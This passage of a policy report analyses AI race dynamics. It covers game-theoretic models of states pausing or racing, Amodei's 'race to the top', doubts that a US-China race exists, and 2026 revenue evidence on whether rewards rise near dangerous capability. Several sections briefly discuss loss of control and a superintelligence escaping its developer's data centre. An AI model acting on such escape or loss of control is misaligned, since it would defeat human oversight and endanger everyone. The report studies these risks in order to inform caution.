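| 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.31 | −0.18 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma, part of the world that Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. The second row is an assurance game, in the world they call Trust. In this game, a state should pause if it thinks its rival is at least 31% likely to pause too. The third row is in the world they call Safe Harmony, where pausing is better even against a rival that is racing. The game changes from the first type to the second when *C* passes about 1.6, and from the second to the third when it passes about 8.9.

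The fourth world, Subversion, occurs only when one state is ahead of the other. Suppose the leader is far enough ahead to win an even race 88% of the time. Once *C* is above about 1.4, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, because it will probably win anyway and has little to gain from the risk. The laggard keeps racing until *C* is above about 3.6, since racing recklessly is its best chance of winning. Between those two values, the leader's caution improves the laggard's chance of winning, and above the higher value both pause.

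Milder competition also makes pausing easier. If the states are level and *W* is 0.7 instead of 1, each pauses whatever the other does once *C* passes 5.9 instead of 8.9. If σ is 0.2 instead of 0.1, each does so once *C* passes 2.2, because a sprint is less likely to decide the race.

The 15% risk is based on surveys of AI researchers. Roussel and colleagues cite median estimates of about 5% for human extinction, an older survey that put bad or extremely bad outcomes at 31%, and a recent one in which 38% to 51% of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on that scale. They chose 15% as a reasonable figure for catastrophes that include a permanent loss of control. But these estimates describe the danger of advanced AI in general, whereas the model treats 15% as the difference in risk between racing and pausing. With a 5% risk, the two changes occur at about 2.9 and 5.2, so the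 range in which the states need to trust each other is much narrower.

The model's assumptions favor pausing, because a pause removes all of the danger and one of the states still ends up with superintelligence. Two states that both pause are in effect running a slower, perfectly safe race. The 0.50 in every row would have to change if safety research might fail or if the pause had to last indefinitely.

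*C* is also hard to estimate for an actual government. Roussel and colleagues argue that it has been rising, citing expert warnings, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, and the AI safety institutes that several governments then set up. This is good evidence of concern, but a government can worry about AI and still worry more about China. Rendall and colleagues report that in early 2025 the Trump administration targeted all of the federal government's probationary staff for dismissal, including most of the employees who worked on AI.

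### Taking the racers at their word

The case for racing depends on AI being powerful enough to defeat a nuclear-armed rival. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept this assumption and argue that it makes racing a terrible idea.

Katzke and Futerman first argue that a race could lead to war. If China believed that an American project would soon make Chinese nuclear weapons useless, it would have a strong reason to attack the project first, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional strikes on data centres. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might avoid an attack and find a problem with each. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it wouldn't be racing, and the United States wouldn't need to race either. The project might stay secret, but huge data centres are difficult to hide. Or China might hold off because it expected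 to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety. China might also steal the technology instead of attacking, but if it could, the American lead would disappear.

The second danger is losing control of the AI. An AI that could overpower every rival army could also overpower its owner's. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence could give one state a decisive advantage only if it arrived very suddenly, because rivals would match or disrupt a gradual advance. But control is also most likely to fail after a sudden leap, because safety methods that worked on the previous system might not work on a vastly more capable one.

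Even a perfectly obedient superintelligence could end American democracy. Whoever controlled it would have the same advantage over the rest of the country that the United States had over China. Americans who want to race in order to defend democracy therefore have to trust a handful of people at home with more power than any government has ever had.

The argument about war is probably the weakest of the three. Leaders might dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it was too late to attack, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over a rival's seemingly harmless research programme. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, where war is already possible.

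Katzke and Futerman conclude that the states are in a "trust dilemma", which is another name for an assurance game. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one in nine chance that its rival will too. In the assurance game between companies at the start of this report, a developer had to be 75% sure that its rival would hold back. Sharing the danger can greatly reduce how much trust a state needs, though it still needs some.

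Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question whether the winner would get a decisive advantage. A much better AI might be enough to dominate a rival, but a slightly better one might not be, and rivals can stay close by stealing models or sabotaging the leader. They add that a race would leave less time to learn from each generation of AI. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each system before the next one replaces it.

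They adjust a table of payoffs to match. The original table is a prisoner's dilemma in which each state gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a lone racer gets 4 and its rival 0. They lower the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1 to account for the dangers, and the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3 to account for their doubts about a decisive advantage.

These changes are not quite enough to produce an assurance game, which would require the lone racer's payoff to be below 3. Racing and holding back are now both worth 3 against a rival that holds back, but racing is still worth 1 against a rival that races, while holding back is worth 0. A state that isn't sure what its rival will do should therefore still race.

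Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that a state's choice affects its rival's. Suppose that racing makes the rival certain to race, while holding back gives a 50% chance that the rival will hold back too. Racing is then worth 1 and holding back is worth 1.5. But the argument works only if the rival sees the first state's restraint in time to respond.

### What each side has to believe

The models give different results mainly because they rest on different assumptions about what governments want and believe. The most important assumption is how a government ranks defeat against catastrophe. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, people who accept that slogan have a *C* of zero or less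 and therefore race.

An example from Katzke and Futerman shows how much the decision to build superintelligence depends on how a government ranks the possible outcomes. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. A government that considers Chinese domination as bad as human extinction will build, because 10% is less than 20%. But if China would also have a 10% chance of losing control, holding back brings a 2% chance of extinction and an 18% chance of Chinese domination. Holding back is then the better choice if domination is less than about 44% as bad as extinction. Most people would probably put it well below that, although the example leaves out whatever the United States would gain by winning.

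A government also has to judge whether its rival will go ahead regardless. If it is certain that the rival will, Tan's cancellation holds and the size of the catastrophe no longer affects its decision. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a state should race then, because they think no rival is certain to race whatever happens. This seems right about China in 2026. However, a government that believes it could not recover from a single misjudgment may prefer to assume that its rival will race.

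Evidence about the rival can change that judgement, which is why it matters so much whether states can verify a pause. Even imperfect evidence can be enough. Suppose a government thinks its rival is only 10% likely to be pausing, and that inspectors would catch a secret project 80% of the time. If the inspectors find nothing, the chance that the rival is pausing rises to 36%. That exceeds the 31% required to justify a pause in the second row of the table from Roussel and colleagues.

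Katzke and Futerman are optimistic that inspections could work. States often reject arms control because inspectors might learn military secrets, particularly if the technology has many civilian uses. But Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would look different from ordinary AI work and would need data centres large enough to detect by satellite. This may be too hopeful, because frontier developers already train commercial models in enormous data centres, and it might be hard to tell when a project to build a better product had become a project to build superintelligence. Better algorithms could also reduce the computing power needed, which would make a project harder to detect by satellite.

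Verification could even intensify a race near its end. Tan expects monitoring to calm a race while both sides are far from AGI, since each can see that it has time. But a state that learned its rival was about to succeed might deploy an unsafe system in desperation. Tan would therefore combine monitoring with an agreement to share the benefits. In the earlier example, increasing the follower's share from 10% to 40% would raise the deployment point from 156 to 625, the value at which the two players together break even.

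Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that states deter one another from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too close. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might delay superintelligence for a while. But they warn that if data centres became well protected against cyberattacks, states would be left threatening missile strikes, and a state might launch one because it had misread what was happening inside a data centre.

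### A race without enemies

The threshold account doesn't depend on this hostility, because even a developer with no rivals is tempted to climb the next rung of Yudkowsky and Soares's ladder. But in the model by Roussel and colleagues, states race only to beat each other. If *W* is zero, meaning that losing safely is as good as winning, neither state races, no matter how little it minds a catastrophe.

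Hostility can push developers toward a dangerous threshold even when they know where it is. Two enemies could know that the next system had exactly a 15% chance of destroying them both, and each might still build it if it was sure the other would. Better measurements of the danger would not stop these enemies, but might stop a lone developer that had underestimated it.

A lasting peace between the United States and China would therefore end the arms race, but not necessarily the danger. In Tan's example, two partners who trusted each other completely and shared everything would wait much longer than two rivals to deploy AI. But they would still deploy it once it was worth more than 625 to them, and the chance of ruin would be the same 20% unless they had used the extra time to make it safer.

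## Two dissenting views: competition can reward safety, and the race is overstated

In every model so far, developers have some reason to go further or faster. Dario Amodei of Anthropic thinks competition also gives them a reason to be careful, because some people would rather work for a careful company or buy from one. Other critics think the race is overstated, because they expect AI's benefits to arrive more slowly than the word "race" suggests or see little advantage in being first.

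### How a careful company might pull others along

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls his strategy a "Race to the Top", in which a company can show that responsible practices are possible and then use "market-like forces" to spread them. This is different from saying that careful people should hurry to build powerful AI before careless people do.

His most detailed example is hiring. Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of whom joined because of a responsible practice it was known for. When such a candidate accepts, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Rivals can also copy safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

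The prisoner's dilemma between developers A and B shows roughly how strong these forces would have to be. In that game, a developer that pushed on alone got 12 points and its cautious rival got 4, while each got 10 if both held back and 6 if both pushed on. Suppose recruits and customers who value caution move *s* points from a developer that pushes on alone to the one that holds back. Pushing on alone then yields 12 − *s* points, and holding back alone yields 4 + *s*. If *s* is above 2, a tenth of the 20-point market, holding back is better whatever the rival does. With *s* = 3, for example, holding back gives A 10 points instead of 9 against a cautious rival, and 7 instead of 6 against one that pushes on.

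Amodei is therefore claiming that safety sells. If he is right, a developer that takes a careless step up Yudkowsky and Soares's ladder earns less than one that takes the same step carefully, and perhaps less than one that stays put.

He also denies that each new model brings a fixed chance of disaster, as if developers were rolling "grim cosmic dice". On his view, the risk depends on how developers train, test and guard their models, and good choices can make it very small. The industry would then have no single danger threshold, because a careful company could safely reach a capability level at which a careless one would cause a catastrophe. But raising the threshold doesn't necessarily make anyone safer, because in Polborn's contest developers respond to better safety research by going further.

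### What customers will pay for

Some customers seem to prefer a careful supplier. Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* credits Anthropic's focus on safety with helping it win large businesses as customers. *Don’t rely on a race to the top* accepts that competition fixes some problems. When a model is unreliable or untrustworthy, customers complain and the developer hurries to fix it. Once one company finds a fix, its rivals have to find one too.

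These problems mostly harm the customer. A bank will pay more for a model that won't leak or delete its records. It has much less reason to pay for a lower chance of global catastrophe, since a catastrophe would hit the bank whichever supplier it used, and nearly all the benefit of reducing that risk would go to other people. Recruits may care more than customers do about harm to others, which could be why Amodei's best example comes from hiring.

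*Don't rely on a race to the top* raises a further difficulty, the "adoption problem". Competition can push developers to be safer without making all of them safe enough. If any single developer can cause the catastrophe, as in Polborn's model, improvements at eleven companies don't help much when the twelfth doesn't improve. The twelfth may even attract customers who find the others too restrictive.

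### The price of leading

Amodei acknowledges "a real tension" in his strategy. A leading company can do more to push others to improve their safety practices, but being ahead "also accelerates the field". He adds in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is behind.

*The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) argues that a leader who accelerates often brings competitors along, and uses OpenAI's o1 as an example. Before OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, researchers had speculated that a model would become more capable if it spent longer reasoning before it answered. OpenAI said little about its methods, but the release showed that the idea worked. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which used the same approach. A safety-minded leader would also speed up its rivals, since they can copy its models' capabilities as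 well as its testing methods.

Gan assumes that a year of safety research removes almost two thirds of the later hazard. On that assumption, if Anthropic's success made each capability level arrive six months sooner, its example would have to reduce the hazard across the industry by about 40% to offset the lost research time, or by nearly two thirds if each level arrived a year sooner. Nobody has measured how much Anthropic has sped up the field or how much safer it has made its rivals.

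The most forceful critic is Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he argues that Anthropic is running two races at once, one to superintelligence and one to the top, and drawing other companies into both. If the "top" is still far too low, as he thinks it is, the second race would not make up for the first. He also cites Amodei's own footnote against him, arguing that if a company can set an example from second place, it doesn't need to lead.

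Amodei partly answers this in his essay. He writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a large part of its lead to act on its mission, and that it would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He also thinks that a general halt is neither feasible nor desirable, and that the industry would have been more dangerous without Anthropic. Mowshowitz grants that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, but says that at other times it doesn't.

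Their main disagreement is about how hard the safety problem is. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic looks great to anyone who thinks its methods can solve the problem. If careful engineering is enough, getting other companies to adopt it is worth a good deal of extra speed in AI development, but otherwise they will copy methods that fail.

### Whether good practices have spread

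Safety frameworks are the clearest example of a practice that spread. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI published its own three months later, and METR has since counted twelve developers with one. But governments were also asking for them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, so it is hard to tell how many were following Anthropic rather than responding to governments.

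A later case was much quicker. In September 2026 Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with employee-level access. Within hours Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called this "a great idea" and wrote that "we will do the same" (Grech, 2026, *Dario Is Right*). By November Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators, and a White House accord had recommended similar steps to the rest of the industry.

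Lawmakers can make a voluntary practice mandatory, which solves part of the adoption problem. Anthropic supported SB 53, a California law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols. But smaller companies are exempt, and a developer can comply by publishing a weak protocol.

All these practices cost little compared with delaying a profitable model. In late February 2026, Anthropic narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a model that could pose a catastrophic risk, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that same month that Amodei had admitted the company struggles to balance safety with profits. Amodei doesn't claim that the race to the top always wins, and he calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real". But Anthropic's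 sales kept growing quickly after it weakened its promise, and if the market strongly rewarded caution, the company best known for caution should have been the last to do so.

Amodei's account of hiring also needs outside confirmation, because his company benefits if people believe it. Mowshowitz worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may name a practice they don't really care about, which would give other companies a false idea of what recruits want. The companies that lost those candidates could say whether they changed anything in response. The best evidence for Amodei would be a company that delayed a valuable model, kept its staff and customers, and then saw a rival do the same. If companies that delay keep losing business, and rivals copy only the practices that require little sacrifice, his view is probably wrong about the decisions that matter most.

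### Rewards that wait for adoption

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and AI to transform society. But they think people and organizations change more slowly than the technology, and that this slower change will set the pace of AI's effects.

Kapoor and colleagues chart opinions about AI by how seriously people take its potential to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles between a capable model and its effects. Many heads of AI companies take the potential seriously but ignore the obstacles, and so do some of the industry's harshest critics, who focus on slowing the technology down. Defenders of existing professions and rules understand the obstacles but tend to treat current institutions as fixed. Kapoor and colleagues count themselves among the few who take both seriously.

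They use medicine as an example. An AI might discover drugs much faster than people can, but clinical trials take years because of regulations and the risks to patients. The discussion often ends there, but they think it should also cover whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing, and how regulators would have to change to allow it.

A capable tool can also fail in real use. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes software from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software looked accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, adoption can lag decades behind invention.

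Slow adoption would weaken the threshold account's link between capability and reward. Suppose that a company's profits grow fivefold only some years after it reaches the next rung of the ladder, instead of at once, and that its investors discount future profits by 10% a year. A developer worth $250 billion, with a private loss of $1 trillion from a catastrophe, would then tolerate these hazards:

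| When profits grow fivefold | Highest hazard it will accept |
|---|---|
| At once | 44% |
| After 10 years | 24% |
| After 20 years | 11% |

A delay makes the developer much more careful, but even with a twenty-year delay it is willing to accept an 11% chance of killing everyone. Adoption may also be much faster in some fields than in medicine, and the growth of AI companies' sales in 2026 suggests that some customers adopted AI quickly.

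A developer can put a new model to work on its own AI research straight away, without waiting for customers to adopt it, for clinical trials or for a regulator's permission. Kapoor and colleagues take this possibility seriously but doubt that current forecasts measure it well. Most tests of whether AI can automate research use tasks with answers that are easy to check, where progress has been rapid. The researchers see a "growing chasm" between these tasks and open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers AI agents wrote. Kapoor and colleagues ran those tests before OpenAI released Astra in September, and they plan to repeat them with newer models.

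They also reject the idea of a single sharp danger point. They expect highly capable models to be widely available, so they want many defences besides making the models safe. They consider resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected of these defences. A model's danger would then depend on how well banks, hospitals and governments had prepared for it, so the same model might do terrible damage one year and much less three years later.

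This fits cyberattacks and other misuse well. It fits the disaster Yudkowsky and Soares describe badly, because a superintelligence that escaped from its developer's data centre could cause harm without hospitals adopting it. Kapoor and colleagues' position would be hard to defend if AI began to do open-ended research that experts accepted, and each generation of models then arrived much faster than the last. Rapid adoption in medicine or other heavily regulated work would also count against it. If neither happens while models keep solving harder checkable problems, their position will look stronger.

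### A race without a finish line

Law professors Arbel and Tokson argue that AI, unlike a race, has no finish line. The United States won the space race by landing people on the Moon, but an AI company or country that takes the lead has to keep defending it.

They also think leads are short. Rivals learn from published papers, hire each other's researchers, and train their own models on the answers of better ones. Anthropic says three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Some technologies are harder to copy because they rely on factories and practical know-how that a rival can't download. The leaders in stealth aircraft and in the most advanced chipmaking machines have kept their advantage for decades. AI products also have few network effects. A model doesn't become much more useful to one customer because others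 use it, so customers can switch easily.

In Polborn's terms, Arbel and Tokson are arguing that the contest isn't very decisive, which would greatly reduce the risk that rivals accept. But although easy switching keeps a lead from lasting, it also means that a company whose model falls behind can lose its customers quickly.

Arbel and Tokson recognize that recursive self-improvement could make a lead last, though they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to let rivals catch up. They also accept that superintelligence could bring enormous strategic advantages, but object to racing for it because nobody knows how to control it. Someone who thinks superintelligence is close could accept most of their article and still believe the winner of a race would gain something.

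*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) argues that military competition in AI does not meet Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race, which requires two or more nations to increase military spending abnormally fast because of their rivalry. Military spending usually grew 4 to 5% a year, but in an arms race it grew more than 10% and sometimes as much as 25%. By one estimate, the US Defense Department spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, about 0.7% of its budget. In October 2025 Paul Scharre, who had led the team behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told Luisa Rodriguez that the share was still only about 1%. He thinks the real competition is over who can learn to use AI well.

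The Pentagon's budget request for AI did grow from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, or about 31% a year. Wallace's test applies to military spending as a whole, though, even if the growth in the AI request looks like an arms race on its own. The test also leaves out most AI investment, which, as Scharre points out, comes from private companies. These companies can race each other without buying weapons.

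Scharre still worries that competition will lead armies to hand more decisions to machines to keep up with faster enemies, and that belief in the race will persuade them to skip tests. His example of skipped tests is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Under pressure to stay on schedule, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, so haste can kill people even without a close rival. These dangers come from many separate decisions about how to use AI, and they could become serious well before any model became capable of causing a catastrophe.

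### Who says that China is racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, argues more narrowly in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* that American companies are racing to build AGI but China isn't. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him calling the story of a US-China race for global dominance largely "a fiction." A race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and he finds that people outside the West rarely describe AI as a race.

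One of his co-authors set out the evidence in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, is about using AI throughout the economy and coping with an ageing population, and it doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. China's five-year plan, released in March 2026, says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state AGI project would need. Some Chinese companies do want to build AGI, but they have much less money than their American rivals. Zhipu AI had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

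This is good evidence of what China is doing, but weaker evidence of what it would do with more chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power wouldn't make sense for Chinese developers, which have fewer advanced chips and less capital. If that is the main reason for China's restraint, more chips could end it. Alibaba's $53 billion plan to pursue superintelligence also shows that the gap in capital isn't always so wide.

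The article also examines who benefits from the story of a race with China. In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. When the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and in every proposal, including one to relax copyright rules for training data. Opponents of a 2024 Californian bill on safety testing warned that it would "let China take the lead". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls this habit of giving up rules in the name of national security "Regulation Sacrifice".

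Rendall and colleagues compare this lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with inside information exaggerated a foreign threat because they stood to gain from the response. They acknowledge that some people who promote the race story believe it. The story could be true even if its promoters profit from it, so the case against it has to rest mainly on what China does.

Talk of a race might also help start one, even if what developers want stays the same. In the earlier example of an assurance game, each developer held back only if it was more than 75% sure that its rival would. If warnings about the rival lower that confidence from 80% to 70%, the developer goes ahead, which gives the rival a good reason to do the same.

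There is a little evidence of this effect. At a 2025 conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant said that the new American plan, which begins by declaring a race for global dominance, had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. This single remark suggests how Chinese policy might change, but it doesn't show that it has.

Even if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, much of the threshold account still holds. American companies would lose a popular argument against regulation, but they would be just as tempted to reach the next level of capability. His view would be harder to defend if China started to pool its computing power for one project, hid its most advanced research, or named superintelligence as a national goal. People would then argue about whether the American warnings had been right or had provoked the race. Dates could help settle that, since a Chinese programme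 that began before the warnings could not have been a response to them.

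## Whether rewards really rise near danger

Yudkowsky and Soares's ladder is a thought experiment, but Anthropic has now opened its accounts to investors, and reporters have obtained some of OpenAI's figures, so it is possible to compare the story with real sales. The idea that rewards rise near danger combines three claims, which need different evidence:

- More capable models earn their developer more. The cleanest evidence would be a developer that released a better model at the old price, with the same computing capacity and the same product around it, and then sold more.
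- Each step in capability earns more than the step before. Showing this also requires a yardstick that divides progress into equal steps.
- The steepest gains lie close to the danger threshold. Showing this requires sales figures for the dangerous skills themselves, and some idea of where the threshold is.

No company publishes its sales broken down by model capability, and nobody knows where the danger threshold is. Policy thresholds are the nearest substitute, and only a few models have reached the high ones.

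### Better models and higher sales

AI companies like to describe their sales by a run rate, which takes recent revenue and scales it up to a full year. These are the run rates of the two largest sellers, in billions of dollars:

| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 9 | about 20 |
| Late May 2026 | 47 | |
| Mid-August 2026 | | over 40 |
| End of September 2026 | 71 | about 50 |
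| End of October 2026 | 81 | |
| End of November 2026 | | about 50 |

Anthropic's first two figures come from Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026). Its October figure comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), and 钛媒体's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026) adds that this was $10 billion more than a month earlier. OpenAI's figures up to August come from PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026). The later ones come from people who spoke to The Wall Street Journal, according to Landymore's *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026).

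The combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from about $29 billion to about $131 billion in ten months, so customers were not just switching from one to the other. Anthropic's share of the total doubled, from 31% to 62%. These shares are rough, partly because Anthropic reports gross revenue, which Futurum Group notes makes its sales look larger beside those of companies that report net. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) also reports that OpenAI would not say how it calculates its run rate. Anthropic gave investors firmer totals of $33.2 billion in revenue for the first nine months of 2026 and $2.5 billion for the same months of 2025, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026).

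Both companies' models improved a great deal over this period, but other things changed too. Computing capacity is an obvious confounder, since a company that is short of chips has to turn customers away. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs were 160% of its revenue in 2025 and 48% in the first half of 2026, according to a Chinese account of the prospectus, 虎嗅网's *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026). That works out at about $7.3 billion for all of 2025 and $7.8 billion for the following six months, so Anthropic was spending on computing about twice as fast as before, while its revenue came in about seven times as fast. Extra capacity was probably necessary for this growth, but it can't explain most of it.

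The effect of better products is harder to separate from the effect of better models. Futurum Group attributes much of Anthropic's growth to Claude Code, a tool that lets the model work directly on a programmer's files. Anthropic earned 83% of its 2025 revenue from usage-based charges, so a model that can work alone for longer brings in more money even if prices and customer numbers stay the same. Existing customers also increased their spending about ninefold in a year. Some were probably giving the models harder work, and others were giving more of their staff access to a tool they already liked.

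Price cuts, by contrast, make a developer's revenue understate how much more useful its models have become, because customers keep more of the benefit. OpenAI lowered the price of some models in the summer of 2026 to compete with Anthropic and others, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *传OpenAI年化营收突破400亿美元* (2026).

The most direct evidence that buyers pay for capability is the age of the models they use. Azhar (2026) found in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* that models no more than six months old bring in over 80% of Anthropic's revenue. Customers move to new models quickly. Some would upgrade even if the old model was good enough, but a developer that stopped releasing models would rely on products that its customers usually abandon within six months.

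The AI industry has shown that better models bring in more revenue, but only recently that they can also be profitable. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 and earned $13 billion in revenue, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). Landymore reports an operating loss of $13.5 billion in OpenAI's latest quarter. Anthropic made its first quarterly operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter of 2026.

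### Whether each step earns more than the last

Anthropic's run rate grew slightly more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026, then by about 70% in the next five. The slowdown is smaller in dollars. Anthropic added about $7.6 billion a month to its run rate up to late May, $6 billion a month from then until the end of September, and $10 billion in October. *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that third-quarter revenue was 45% higher than the second quarter's. That is very fast for a company of this size but slow for Anthropic. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the company has told investors growth may slow sharply.

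Months are a poor measure of progress, however, because the models may improve more in some months than in others. In November 2026, OpenAI published a better measure, its record of pretraining loss, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining is the stage at which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has never seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The usual scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size and the computing power used to train it, would have suggested a slowdown.

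From 2022 through 2025, OpenAI's revenue run rate rose from very little to about $20 billion, or $5 billion a year. In the first eleven months of 2026 it rose by another $30 billion, a pace of about $33 billion a year. The run rate grew six or seven times faster in dollars while the loss fell seven times faster, so the revenue gained for each unit of improvement hardly changed.

Each unit of improvement multiplied revenue by less than before. By the old standard, OpenAI made five or six years of progress in 2026, but its revenue run rate grew only two and a half times, which is less than one rung of the ladder.

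This comparison has several weaknesses. The same reduction in loss may be worth more at some levels than at others, since a small improvement in prediction can let a model finish a job it couldn't finish before. OpenAI may not yet be selling the models with the lowest loss, and customers take time to adopt new models. The comparison also covers only one company, whose sales had just stalled. Still, these figures show little sign that each step earns more than the last.

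Investors might see rising rewards before customers do. Anthropic was valued at $965 billion in May, about 21 times its revenue run rate, and at $1.5 trillion when it sold shares to the public in November, about 19 times. Because the multiple had not risen, investors up to that point were paying for higher sales, not for a belief that each dollar of sales was worth more than before. The shares then opened 34% above the offer price, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). By early December they were 45% above the offer price.

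OpenAI's investors have been less generous. The company bought back employees' shares in August at a valuation of $852 billion, the same as in March, and Forlini reports that it has since lowered its target for a new funding round and is still struggling to raise the money. Its models improved throughout this period, so investors seem to be paying for a company's position among its rivals at least as much as for what its models can do.

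### Cybersecurity

The best argument that rewards might rise fastest near danger comes from cybersecurity, where defenders compete with attackers. A bank that uses the second-best model to look for flaws in its software may miss one that a thief with the best model finds. A slightly better model could therefore be very valuable, and its value grows as attackers improve.

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 tested whether rewards rise near danger. Anthropic kept the model off general sale because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to about a dozen partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than forty other organizations that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers found them. It offered up to $100 million in free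 use. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) that the model read and $125 per million that it wrote, five times the price of Anthropic's Opus 4.6.

The price suggests that developers can charge much more for a model with dangerous skills, although a bigger model also costs more to run, and buyers were also paying for its other abilities. But the danger limited the market to a few dozen customers. At five times the price, Anthropic had to sell a fifth as much to earn the same revenue, and it gave much of the work away in the early months.

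OpenAI's release of Astra in September was closer to an experiment. Astra had passed a Critical threshold, so if rewards jump near danger, OpenAI's sales should have jumped after the release. Its run rate did rise by up to $10 billion between mid-August and the end of September. But according to 金融界, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had already risen more than 20% in July, before Astra was on sale, and after September it stalled.

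GPT-6.2, the successor that OpenAI released in November, is a stronger example. It could break into the hardest simulated company network that British government testers had built, yet the people whose accounts Forlini and Landymore relay blame its poor reception for some of OpenAI's trouble. One early tester "genuinely hated" parts of it and preferred Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding. The model can't be the whole explanation, since sales had stopped growing before it came out, but its hacking ability evidently did not make up for how unpleasant it was to work with.

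Because OpenAI put limits on Astra, this case is a test of what a developer earns from a dangerous model with safeguards on. OpenAI's security products, sold under the name Daybreak, are a major focus for the company, and it told The Wall Street Journal that cybersecurity was opening "significant new commercial opportunities". It hasn't published how much those products earn.

### Biology

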